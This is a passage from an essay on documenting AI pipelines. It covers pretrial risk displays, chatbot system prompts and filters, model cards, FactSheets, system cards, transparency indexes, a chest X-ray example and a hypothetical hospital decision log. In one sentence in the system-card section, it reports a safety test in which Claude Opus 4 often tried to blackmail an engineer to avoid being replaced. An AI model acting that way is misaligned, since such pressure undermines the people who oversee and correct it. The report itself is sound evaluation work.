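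In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) tested other variations on 246 people who work in pretrial courts. Participants read either the chance of success or the chance of failure, given as a probability or as a frequency such as "3 in 10". *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias*, a summary of the same study, reports that neither variation changed their recommendations overall. The level of risk affected recommendations when the accused person was White, but not when the person was Black. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* (2025) likewise found that 298 judges, lawyers and pretrial officers made similar decisions whether they saw a single probability, such as 40%, or a range from 30% to 50%.

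All three studies compared one way of showing numbers with another. None replaced a number with a word or an estimate with a recommendation, the changes that had large effects in the hotline and jury experiments. Court staff, who deal with such cases all the time, may also rely less on any display than jurors do. We can't tell from these studies which explanation is right.

They do show that people can use the same output in different ways. Participants in the 2025 study interpreted the probability subjectively or made up their own criteria for risk. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically, to manage the competing pressures they faced. A hospital that wants to know the effect of its screen would therefore have to observe how its own nurses use it.

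### Chatbots

With chatbots, a company can change what people see in several ways without touching the training data or the model.

One thing that shapes outputs is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. Suppose a pharmacy chain and a hospital use the same model. In its prompt, the pharmacy instructs the model to keep answers short and suggest the chain's own products. The hospital instructs it to name its sources and advise anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A man who asks both chatbots about heartburn could get an advertisement for antacids from the pharmacy's chatbot and a question about his heart from the hospital's.

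Another is a filter, typically a separate program that checks the user's message or the model's answer and blocks anything it considers unsafe. Like any classifier, it needs a threshold. A strict filter on questions about overdoses may stop some people from harming themselves, but may also block a nurse who needs the maximum safe dose for a child. If the filter replaces the answer with a polite refusal, she may assume the model lacked the information.

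The interface also affects how users see a model's outputs. Designers decide whether to show one answer or several and in what order, whether to add links, and whether to place a warning above the answer or in small print below it. Developers can also train a model to do some of these things, so a user who reads "please see a doctor" can't tell whether the advice comes from training or from the system prompt. The user couldn't find out from a datasheet for the training data, even a complete one.

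Small design choices can change how much people trust an answer. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The answers covered nine topics, including vaccines, inflation and gun control. Some participants saw an answer with links to sources, others saw one with coloured highlighting to show how certain the model was, and others saw one with a made-up percentage of users who had found it helpful.

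Links increased trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Highlighting reduced trust, even when some of it was green to indicate high certainty. Participants also trusted an answer more when the made-up percentage was high. They rated their trust mostly on questions about public affairs, and these ratings don't directly show that people made worse decisions.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) studied decisions by giving 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers that an OpenAI model had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. All participants saw the same answers, but they were split into four equal groups. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, another saw one score for the entire answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone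 could check the answers by following links or searching the web.

Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the chatbot 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who were shown no uncertainty. Scores for each step didn't change agreement, but participants who saw them checked less. They had an estimated 31.8% chance of clicking a link, compared with 55.7% without the scores, and a 24.7% chance of searching the web, compared with 34.2%. Some may have felt, after seeing the diagram of the reasoning, that the checking had already been done. Accuracy was between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

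Highlighting lowered trust in one experiment and raised agreement in the other. The experiments used different tasks and displays, and Villavicencio and colleagues also calculated uncertainty differently for words and for steps, so their result doesn't reflect layout alone. A company that adds an uncertainty display can't assume it will make users more careful, and would have to test its own design.

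### Can't users see the output for themselves?

One could object that presentation needs no documentation because it is the one part of the system that users can see. A nurse knows that her screen shows "high need", and anyone can take a screenshot. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that transparency should help users understand the behaviour they observe when they use a system. They value datasheets mainly because datasheets help developers describe their systems honestly. On this view, users can already see the presentation and need information about the rest of the system.

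The objection is right that a description of the screen would often be redundant, but the nurse sees only one version. She can't tell from the screenshot that the hospital considered showing a percentage and rejected it because checking would take 30 hours, or that half of the flagged patients don't have high need. If the hospital tested both screens on a dozen nurses, she doesn't know the result. Unusually, Pennsylvania's commission published its comparison of six displays, including the finding that most of the differences didn't matter. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can test their designs on real searches, and think the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

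The objection also depends on the affected person being the user. The patients on model B's list never see the nurse's screen. If the programme has 80 places, the patient ranked 81st gets no letter telling her that a list exists. A rejected job applicant may learn only that the firm chose somebody else, and can't ask whether the recruiter saw "medium" or "31st of 200". These people have no output to inspect unless the organisation tells them, or a public body publishes a record of how it uses the algorithm.

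Partnership on AI recommends that documentation for a complete system summarise the surrounding product and software design choices that affect how the model operates. System documentation is a sensible place for most of this information because dataset creators rarely have it.

How outputs are presented belongs in a datasheet in one case, when decisions made using those outputs become training data. Suppose the hospital later trains a new model to predict which patients its nurses enrol. The nurses' decisions become the labels, and those decisions depend partly on what was on the screen. A creator could truthfully write that the labels came from "enrolment decisions by experienced nurses" without telling developers that each nurse saw the words "high need" when deciding.

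## How much do model cards, FactSheets and system cards add?

FactSheets and model cards, which document later stages of the pipeline, both appeared in 2018, within months of the first draft of "Datasheets for Datasets". Leading AI companies now also publish long reports called system cards when they release a model. These documents contain much that a datasheet can't, especially about testing, but much less about the alternatives developers rejected or what happens after someone receives a result.

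### Model cards

A model card is a one- or two-page document about a trained model, written by whoever releases it. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), including Gebru, designed it as a companion to the datasheet in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They hoped its readers would range from developers choosing between models to people affected by a model who might use its card to seek a remedy.

The model card template has nine sections. Developers describe the model and its intended use, the data they trained it on, the measures and data they tested it with, and the test results. They also discuss ethical questions and add any warnings or advice. The remaining section covers "factors" that may change how well the model works, such as a person's age, the type of camera or the lighting. Developers test the model separately for each factor they can, and for combinations of factors.

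Mitchell and colleagues use a 1976 lawsuit to explain why models need to be tested on combinations of groups. In the lawsuit, Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired were White secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men in factory jobs. A model can likewise perform well for women overall and for Black people overall but poorly for Black women.

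With results by group, the hospital in the earlier example would have seen how much worse model A did for group two, which it couldn't learn from the datasheet or the overall accuracy. Developers also state which performance measures and threshold they chose, and why. These choices involve value judgments that a datasheet doesn't cover.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards, one of them for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The stated reason for the model's threshold of 0.5 is that all four measured error rates fell between 4% and 14% at that level. The results by group show that the model too often labelled older men as smiling when they weren't. They also warn in the card that nobody tested the model by race or skin type, because the dataset had no such labels. The card doesn't mention any other model that the developers considered.

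The other card covers a commercial model that scores online comments for "toxicity", and compares its first version with its fifth. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. This card gives no threshold because its performance measure doesn't depend on one. Each website using the scores has to decide how toxic a comment must be before a moderator sees it. The developers state that the model is not for fully automated moderation, but they can't record whether a website followed that advice.

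Model cards are weaker at documenting data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to describe proprietary training data in detail, and in that case ask for a basic breakdown by group. They leave annotators' pay, instructions and disagreements to the dataset's own documentation.

The cards may also be hard to understand for the people they are supposed to protect. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) cites a concern that they suit practitioners and regulators better than those affected by a model's outputs. The smile detector's card, for example, uses technical terms such as "false omission rate" and "bootstrap resampling".

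### FactSheets

A FactSheet describes a complete AI service, which may contain several models. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard, usually on the basis of its own tests. The company that sells the service writes the FactSheet for its customers, who are often software developers who know little about training models.

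Arnold and colleagues at IBM argued that safe components can make an unsafe system. For example, a service might turn speech into text, translate the text and read the translation aloud, using a separate model for each step. If each model handles 95% of sentences correctly and their errors are independent, about 86% of sentences get through all three without a mistake (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). Three accurate model cards wouldn't include that figure, and checking it would require testing the whole service.

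*Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the FactSheet with 39 questions. Suppliers describe the service's outputs, the procedures for using it, how they tested it and whether any third party did. They also explain how they watch for a decline in performance and how someone might attack or abuse the service.

Several questions connect the model to its data. Suppliers state whether each training dataset has a datasheet, whether they transformed the data in ways the datasheet doesn't describe, and whether they reweighted the data before training. However, a developer who put the data weights in the training code could truthfully answer "no" to the last question.

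The 39 questions don't cover why the supplier chose a target variable or which models it rejected. A supplier also can't describe the screen that each customer will build around its service.

Hind and colleagues asked nine developers at IBM to write FactSheets for their own models, and the exercise showed how quickly people forget what they did. One dataset had only 1,000 rows, and a data scientist had reduced its 25 columns to 12. Reconstructing the changes took several hours over two days, even though the data scientist was still available. Other developers couldn't remember which settings they had tried on the way to the final model. If nobody writes down the rejected settings at the time, a later document probably won't include them, however good its questions are.

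Most of the developers also assumed that bias would not be a problem, and some answered that the question was not applicable. When the researchers pressed them, bias sometimes turned out to be possible. Six of the nine then tried a version with only ten questions, and still found it difficult and time-consuming.

### System cards

A system card is a developer's report on a system as people will use it, and it covers the system's tests and safeguards. The developer usually publishes it on the day of release for customers, researchers, journalists and officials. There is no standard template, so each company decides what to include.

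OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes a router, a program that sends each message to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons for longer. The router affects the answer a person gets, but it wouldn't appear in a model card for either model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, includes tests of how the model behaves when it can act on its own. In one fictional scenario, it often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Both cards contain much less detail about training data, and mainly list broad types of source, such as public web pages and data from other companies.

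Developers publish new cards often. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection that turns these reports into trading cards for comparison, has separate entries for GPT-5 and six successors, 5.1 to 5.6. A card for each version helps a careful reader, but a customer whose supplier switches versions has to notice that the old card no longer applies.

### How fully developers complete them

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 things that documentation might explain, drawn mainly from 26 guidelines on AI ethics. The model card template covers 20 of them and the FactSheet 24. The researchers also read ten actual model cards. Earlier studies had singled out five of these as good examples, and together those five covered 13 of the 43 items. The other five, for models popular on Hugging Face in early 2025, together covered 11.

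Almost all of the ten cards gave the model's intended uses, but fewer discussed its limitations. Only one reported an audit, and none explained a trade-off between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness, or how a person could override the model's predictions.

Ten cards is a small sample, and one researcher did most of the coding. But other researchers had praised half of the cards, and an item counted as covered if even one card in the group mentioned it, so a typical card probably does worse. Developers have some incentive to write model cards, since *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analyzed about 32,000 of them, found that they had a moderate effect on downloads.

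For the largest developers, the best evidence comes from an annual index that scores companies out of 100, with one point for each piece of information they disclose. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), covers 13 companies. It counts disclosures in any public document, so a short system card alone can't explain a low score.

The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be because the researchers replaced many of the index's items and made others harder to satisfy. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

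The index divides its items into three domains:

- **Data and other inputs.** Companies disclosed least here, and also differed most from one another. Training data and computing power were among the most opaque topics.
- **The model.** Most companies published many test results, but often without enough detail on their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the same team, six of the 13 scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. The six include Google, Amazon and OpenAI.
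- **Downstream use.** Companies disclosed very little about how people use their models or what effect the models have on the economy. Differences between companies in this domain came partly from how much they published about their usage policies.

A reader can learn how well a model did on dozens of tests without learning what went into it or how people use it. Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI disclosed except its rewards for people who report faults and its policy on keeping and deleting data. It also disclosed some things OpenAI did not. Both companies were still in the middle group, which had an average score of 36.

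IBM scored 95, the highest in the three years of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's customers may explain its score better than FactSheets do. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points for data and other inputs as the rest did. Unlike a person with a chatbot subscription, a bank that wants to use a model can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers.

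Making a model available for download doesn't solve the problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. People outside the company can run these models but can't work out exactly what data they were trained on.

### A datasheet and a model card for chest X-rays

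In 2022 Christian Garbin and Oge Marques wrote a datasheet for ChestX-ray8, a collection of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, and a model card for CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia in such images. They did this to show how the two forms work in medicine. The public record on the dataset and model shows what a hospital could learn from reading the two forms together and what it would still have to find out.

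*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 108,948 images from 32,717 patients. The labels cover eight diseases, and a program extracted them from the text of radiologists' reports. A program can easily misread "no sign of pneumonia" or "pneumonia cannot be excluded". *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reports that programs make errors on such negative and uncertain statements, and that radiologists who review the images frequently disagree with the labels.

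Rajpurkar, Irvin and Zhu, in *CheXNet*, had four radiologists label the test images and found that the model did better on them than the average radiologist. Readers of both documents can therefore see that the model was trained on labels a program extracted from reports, but tested on labels radiologists assigned by reading the images. This difference matters for judging the result, and the datasheet alone could not have shown it.

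However, the two documents rely on different versions of the data. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained CheXNet on ChestX-ray14, a later release with labels for 14 diseases. The Radiological Society of North America lists both versions under one entry, *ChestX-ray8 (also referred to as ChestX-ray14)* (2026). Researchers also mix them up. *Deploying deep learning models on unseen medical imaging using adversarial domain adaptation* describes "ChestX-ray8" as having eight labels but 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Wang and colleagues give fewer images from more patients, so the addition of new patients can't alone explain the difference. A hospital that wants to know which patients' images CheXNet was trained on could easily look up the wrong figures.

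Links between documents can also be unhelpful. RSNA has a structured entry for CheXNet as well, based on an article that cites the model. The entry doesn't specify the intended users, and for details of the model's limitations it only refers readers to the original paper and a model card. It also omits the specific design, which the original paper's abstract describes as a neural network with 121 layers.

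The headline result depends on a choice of measure. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared the model with radiologists on the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2*t* / (2*t* + *f* + *m*),

where *t* is the number of pneumonia cases found, *f* the number of false alarms and *m* the number of cases missed. The formula counts a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia. With a low threshold, a model might find 80 of them and raise 80 false alarms, for an F1 of 160/260, or 0.615. With a higher threshold, it might find 60 and raise 35 false alarms, and 120/195 is also 0.615. A hospital that worries about sending pneumonia patients home would much prefer the low threshold, but the F1 score gives it no reason to.

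A well-written model card would include the threshold the developers used in the test and why they chose it, but an outsider would still have trouble checking the result. *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet* (2025) notes that the original F1 score was for pneumonia only and that the images with expert labels are not public. It reports F1 for all 14 diseases, with a separate threshold set for each disease to get the best score.

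Neither form has a place for the hospital's own decisions. The hospital has to set a threshold for its own patients, choose whether radiologists see the model's output before or after they form an opinion, and decide what staff should do with a positive result overnight, when there may be no radiologist in the building.

### Do separate documents add up?

Some facts don't belong in any single document because they concern how two things relate, such as whether a model's test questions also appeared in its training data. If they did, a high score may show only that the model had memorised the answers. Even perfect datasheets for the training set and the test set might not reveal the overlap, because someone has to compare the two sets. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed such overlap.

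A model card can also report results without revealing the choice behind them. If the hospital picks model B, the model's card will show equal miss rates for the two groups, which looks like a plain fact about it. Readers need model A's results to see what group one lost by that choice, but model A probably has no card because it was never used.

Defenders of separate documents can reply that separation divides the work sensibly. Developers would waste effort if each had to describe the same dataset afresh, and most would do it badly because they weren't there when the creators collected the data. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) moves the data section of its model card to a separate data card for this or a similar reason. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) also treats the two cards as separate components. Separation also lets specialists adapt one document without rewriting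 the others, as a radiotherapy team did with *AID-RT*, a model card for their field.

Some evidence suggests that dividing the work is practical. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, followed a healthcare AI organisation for three months as it wrote FactSheets for four models. In this method, each person fills in the part they know: a data scientist describes the training, and whoever runs the model describes the monitoring. The team had no training in designing documents for users, but it produced a template that met its readers' needs and worked for different models.

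The study is limited because its researchers worked at IBM, which had developed the method, and interviewed readers about only two of the four models. More importantly, everyone who supplied facts belonged to one organisation, and a small team was responsible for collecting the facts and taking drafts back to readers. Nobody has that job for ChestX-ray8 and CheXNet. The institute that made the images, the researchers who trained the model and a hospital that might use it have no common manager, and none of them is responsible for checking that the documents refer to the same version.

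The reply is therefore a good argument for writing the parts separately, but it doesn't show that the parts will fit together. Exact version numbers would have prevented the confusion over the X-rays with almost no effort. Recording rejected models would take more work, and developers would have to do it during development, before they forget.

The table rates what each type of document is designed to cover, not how well people complete it. "Full" means the standard form covers the main choices at that stage, and "partial" means it covers some of them. System cards have no standard form, so their ratings are based on what leading developers usually publish.

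| Pipeline stage | Datasheet | Model card | FactSheet | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Partial: why the dataset exists | Partial: intended use | Partial: intended use | Partial: intended use |
| Collection | Full | Partial: summary of the data | Partial: consent, links to datasheets | Partial: broad types of source |
| Labelling | Partial: method, but not instructions or disagreements | None: left to the datasheet | None: left to the datasheet | Partial: general mention of hired workers |
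| Model choice and training | None | Partial: type of model and method | Partial: method and some reweighting | Partial: outline of the method |
| Testing | Partial: recommended procedure | Full | Full | Partial: many results, less on methods |
| Output presentation | None | Partial: threshold | Partial: description of outputs | Partial: filters and routing |
| Use and monitoring | Partial: unsuitable uses of the data | Partial: unsuitable uses of the model | Partial: procedures and checks for decline | Partial: safeguards and usage rules |

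## What would a record of the whole pipeline contain?

Model cards and FactSheets contain little about the options that developers rejected. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argued that understanding a model's inner workings isn't enough to judge whether the model is justified. They wanted designers to document the values and constraints that shaped the problem, how these entered the model, and how the model's outputs inform final decisions.

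Their main example is credit scoring. A lender that wants to avoid losses might have its model predict the chance of default, while one that wants the highest profit might have it predict the profit from each applicant. Lenders can also use the same prediction in different ways. One might reject everyone whose chance of default is above 50%, while a credit union might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use the prediction to find people in neglected neighbourhoods who would accept a higher interest rate than they needed to.

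Pipeline-level transparency means disclosing the decisions developers made at every stage and their reasons for them. A description of the finished model would give the target variable and perhaps the threshold. Selbst and Barocas also want developers to disclose the options they considered and rejected, and their reasons.

A hypothetical lawsuit in the same article shows why reasons matter. Journalists discover that a lender's model, which uses social media data, disadvantages Black applicants. If a lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan, she can only answer that the two are correlated. A record of the model's development might let her show that her team tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including the data narrowed the racial gap. The record could also hurt the lender, for instance if the team had rejected a fairer model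 that worked just as well.

### Questions for each stage

Partnership on AI's ABOUT ML project has the most detailed list of questions for such a record, starting with those to answer before anyone writes code. *Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles*, an early draft from the project, asks teams to state the system's goals, its unacceptable uses, and which risks would be "serious enough to halt the project". If the hospital had decided in advance to reject any model that missed more than half of the high-need patients in either group, it would have rejected Model A, which missed 60% in group two.

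Partnership on AI asks developers to document which type of model they chose and why, what they optimised it for, and how its capacity compares with the size of the dataset. They also document the output structure, which might be a yes or no, a score or a range. In high-stakes systems, the output should show uncertainty about both the prediction and the goal. The hospital could show uncertainty about the goal by reporting where a patient ranks on two definitions of need instead of one.

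The questions on evaluation cover which measures suit each use, how the developers built the test set, and how they checked for overfitting, which is when a model learns patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Developers also state how far performance may fall in real use before it becomes unacceptable. Partnership on AI advises teams to choose their measures before they choose a type of model. In the Catalan prison study, accuracy and balanced accuracy favoured different tools, so a team that chose its measure after seeing the results could have picked whichever one favoured the tool it already liked.

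At the integration stage, developers connect the model to other software. They document how errors from different models combine, what the system logs, where it runs, and how it processes inputs and outputs. They would also document the hospital's rounding rule, which determines whether a score of 0.4963 counts as 0.5.

The last group of questions concerns monitoring and updates. Partnership on AI asks what triggers an update, who is responsible for it, who takes over if that person leaves, and whether old versions remain available. A model can also be valid for only a limited time, so the hospital might retest its model after a year, or sooner if its patients have changed by more than a set amount. At every stage, teams record whom they consulted outside the organisation and what they changed as a result.

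The early draft grew into a longer reference document, in which Partnership on AI still calls its suggestions preliminary and leaves detailed instructions on running the process to future versions. Partnership on AI reports that organisations, including many of its partners, have begun to implement recommendations from the research the document draws on. This suggests interest, but it is much weaker evidence than a pilot that measured how long the questions took to answer and whether the answers changed any decisions.

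### An audit from inside the company

Someone has to make sure teams answer such questions. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) gave this job to company employees who don't work on the product. These auditors start before launch and judge the system against the company's own stated principles. They can see training data and intermediate models, whereas outside auditors often see only a system's outputs.

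The audit has five stages, and each produces its own documents.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review what the system is for and whom it might harm | Product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built which part, and interview them | Map of the people involved, system overview, interview findings |
| Collecting documents | Check that the product team's records are complete | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
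| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Risk analysis, plan for fixing problems, design history file, summary report |

Datasheets and model cards serve as evidence for the auditors in the third stage. The interviews can reveal things that neither document covers, such as what the developers assumed when they chose a measure of success.

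The design history file is the closest of these documents to a record of the whole pipeline. The idea comes from medical devices, where US law requires manufacturers to document each stage of development, including reviews, tests and changes. Raji and colleagues' version for algorithms collects all the documents from an audit so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions.

They illustrate the audit with two invented clients. One wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors find that the smile detector works less well for some groups, and the remedies include more varied training data and a screen where customers can turn on the automatic trigger, which is off by default. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger, so the company might delay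 or cancel the project.

Both clients are fictional, so they can't show whether a real company would give up a profitable contract on its auditors' advice. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. They see internal audits as one part of a larger system of checks and suggest that outside auditors could also use the documents.

### Records that software can keep

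When IBM's developers wrote FactSheets, some could no longer remember which settings they had tried. Software can record settings as people work. *DAG Card is the new Model Card* (2021) proposes documenting pipelines instead of models, using cards that a program generates from the pipeline's code. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of steps joined by arrows that never form a loop.

*Reasonable Scale Machine Learning with Open-Source Metaflow* (2023) describes Metaflow, a tool with this feature. In the paper's toy example, the pipeline prepares a dataset, trains models in parallel and joins the results. The developer adds a short instruction to the code, and Metaflow produces a card for each run, showing the steps and some of the values. Metaflow can also save every variable from a run, including datasets, settings and trained models. With such a tool, the hospital would still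 have model A, but the card wouldn't show why the hospital chose B.

*Workflow Cards* (2026) focuses on what happened during a particular run, such as the settings people chose and the changes they made to the data. The cards summarise logs that are too long and technical for most people to read. In tests, they nearly doubled the quality of answers to questions about a run, compared with querying the logs through their database structure.

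*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, a system that tracks individual examples. It lets a person whose data helped train a model find out when and how the developers used that data. FG-Trac first replaces the person's identifier with a hash, a fixed-length code that is computed from the identifier and is very hard to reverse. It then logs whether the example went into training or testing, when the model processed it, and which version of the model it was.

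FG-Trac also estimates how much each training example influenced the model's result on another example. It does this at several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training. At checkpoint *c*, let *g*(*c*, *i*) be the gradient for example *i*, a list of numbers that shows how the error on *i* would change if each of the model's adjustable numbers rose slightly. The influence of training example *j* on example *i* is

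*I*(*j* → *i*) = Σ *g*(*c*, *i*) · *g*(*c*, *j*),

where Σ adds up the results for all the checkpoints, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. For gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 3), the result is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. A positive total means that learning from *j* also tended to reduce the error on *i*. In one test, a picture of a deer had influence scores of up to 12.14 on other deer and about −1.6 on pictures of animals such as frogs and cats.

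Anyone who controls a log could edit it later, so FG-Trac makes changes detectable. Suppose there are four records. The system hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, and 3 with 4), and then hashes those two results together to get a single hash called the root. It publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite unnoticed. Changing any record would change the root. To check record 3, an auditor needs only that record, the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the published root. With a million records, the auditor would need only about 20 extra hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

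Chen and colleagues timed one pass through the training data for one collection of ordinary pictures and two of brain scans.

| Dataset | Without tracing | With tracing | Increase | Size of log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (60,000 pictures) | 9.31 seconds | 9.47 seconds | Under 2% | 1.2 GB |
| ABIDE (871 people) | 0.53 seconds | 1.31 seconds | 2.5 times as long | 1.1 GB |
| ADHD-200 (582 people) | 0.28 seconds | 0.83 seconds | 2.9 times as long | 0.5 GB |

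Tracing hardly affected accuracy or prediction time, but the models were small. The computation needed to measure influence grows with the number of examples, checkpoints and parameters, so tracing every training example for a large language model would require far more computation.

A matching root shows that nobody has altered the records since the system published that root. It doesn't show that the records were complete or correct at that point, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could switch off the logging beforehand. A patient could use FG-Trac to confirm that her records helped train model B, but not to find out why the hospital chose that model or its target variable.

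### Scoring what a reader can see

An organisation comparing several models might want a quick measure of how much it can find out about each. Barclay, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models*, adapted one from manufacturing, where companies use it to judge how well they can see into their supply chains. The contributors to a model are its data sources and the people who shaped it. A reviewer gives the information about each contributor a score from 1 to 4 for quantity (*q*), accuracy (*a*) and freshness (*f*). The contributor's visibility is

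*v* = √(*q* × √(*a* × *f*)),

and the model's overall score is the average of *v* across all contributors.

In Barclay and colleagues' example, a curator labels data from an outside source and an engineer in the same laboratory trains a model on it. Viewed from that laboratory soon afterwards, the source scores 3 on everything and the curator and engineer each score 4, so the model's overall score is (3 + 4 + 4)/3, or 3.67. A few years later, the curator and engineer drop to 3 because the staff may have moved on. The source's freshness score falls to 2, which lowers its visibility to √(3 × √6), or about 2.71, and the model's overall score to 2.90. A model from strangers scores about 1.3 if its documentation is sparse but 3.46 if its documentation is excellent, which is higher than the 2.90 for the laboratory's own older model.

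Barclay and colleagues also scored real models, giving 3.12 to DistilBERT, a small language model. They accept that reviewers' judgements are subjective and hope software will eventually replace some of those judgements.

The formula is flawed because it gives quantity as much weight as accuracy and freshness combined. Suppose two contributors both have up-to-date documentation, with a freshness score of 3. The first has plenty of information that is demonstrably wrong (*q* = 4, *a* = 1), and the second has very little information, all of it verified (*q* = 1, *a* = 4). The first gets a visibility score of 2.63 and the second only 1.86, so a buyer who relied on the score would prefer the wrong information.

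Averaging can also hide a gap. If the hospital scored 4 for its data source, its labelling and its engineers, but 1 for whoever designed the nurses' screen, its average would still be 3.25. Reporting the lowest score next to the average would make the gap obvious. The reviewer would also have to think of the screen designer as a contributor, and none of Barclay and colleagues' examples includes a screen designer.

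### A decision log for the hospital

A decision log can be much simpler than any of these systems. The table shows one for the hospital, covering five decisions. In practice, each entry would also include a date and the model version it applied to. The hospital and all its figures are invented.

| Decision | Other options | Reason | Decider | Evidence | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
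| Target variable: at least three flare-ups of chronic conditions next year | Spending; emergency visits | Spending understates the needs of people who have trouble getting care | Medical director | Comparison of the three targets on past records | Patients with one costly operation, who would rank higher on spending |
| Labelling: count flare-ups using diagnosis codes | Have nurses read every patient's notes | Reading all the notes would take months | Head of data | Nurses read 200 patients' notes and found 20 flare-ups without a code, 15 of them in group two | Patients whose flare-ups have no code |
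| Model choice: model B | Model A | B has equal miss rates for the two groups | Steering group, including two patients | Test on 1,000 patients | Ten more high-need patients in group one go without help, and ten more in group two receive it |
| Threshold: 0.5 | None considered before launch | It was the software's default | Nobody; an engineer left the setting alone | None before launch. A check six months later found that 0.6 would flag 80 patients, 52 of them with high need | Patients with scores near 0.5 |
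| Screen design: the words "high need" | "About a 50% chance"; three bands | Checking 120 patients would take 30 hours | Head of nursing | Estimate of 15 minutes per patient; no test with nurses | The 40 high-need patients whom the screen lists as "low need" |

With these entries in one place, a reader can spot problems that could go unnoticed in separate documents. The steering group chose model B because it missed 40% of high-need patients in each group. But the test relied on diagnosis codes, and most of the flare-ups without a code were in group two. The test may therefore not have counted some of that group's high-need patients, and the model's true miss rate for group two could be well above 40%.

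The threshold and the screen also work badly together. The nurses see 120 names for 80 places, all with the same label, so the screen doesn't help them choose. With a threshold of 0.6, the model would find eight fewer high-need patients but raise 32 fewer false alarms, and everyone it flagged would get a place. Raji and colleagues warn that decisions that make sense individually can lead to failures when they interact. Here the engineer and the head of nursing may never have discussed how their decisions would interact.

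The column for who made each decision partly addresses Miceli's objection that datasheets list people without showing who had power over whom. A reader can see that patients had a say in choosing the model but not the target or screen. An auditor would have to talk to the two patients to find out how much influence they had on the steering group, because the log doesn't show this.

The threshold entry is the most embarrassing and may be the most useful, since the hospital could change the threshold in an afternoon. It is unclear whether staff would write such an entry honestly.

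### Costs and risks

A team may train hundreds of models, and a log with a paragraph on each would be too long for most people to find the entries that matter. Partnership on AI warns that a company could hide important facts among many trivial ones, or let its disclosures become like terms of service, which protect the company but inform hardly anyone. Teams could sensibly let software record routine settings and write entries only for value-laden decisions. But a team can overlook such a decision, as the hospital did with its threshold. A fixed list of decisions that every team must cover would help, even if some entries recorded only that nobody had considered an alternative.

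Documentation also takes staff time. Partnership on AI expects the first round to take the most work, because teams have to train people, set up tools and uncover assumptions that nobody wrote down. Later updates should be easier, though there is no agreement on which changes to a model should require an update.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. Selbst and Barocas reply that a company can explain its choices without publishing the model, but they accept that it may not want to reveal its strategy or values. A list of failed experiments could save a competitor months of work, which is a fair reason to keep it from the public. An insurer that chose to predict spending because it cared more about costs than health might be embarrassed to admit that, but patients have an interest in knowing it.

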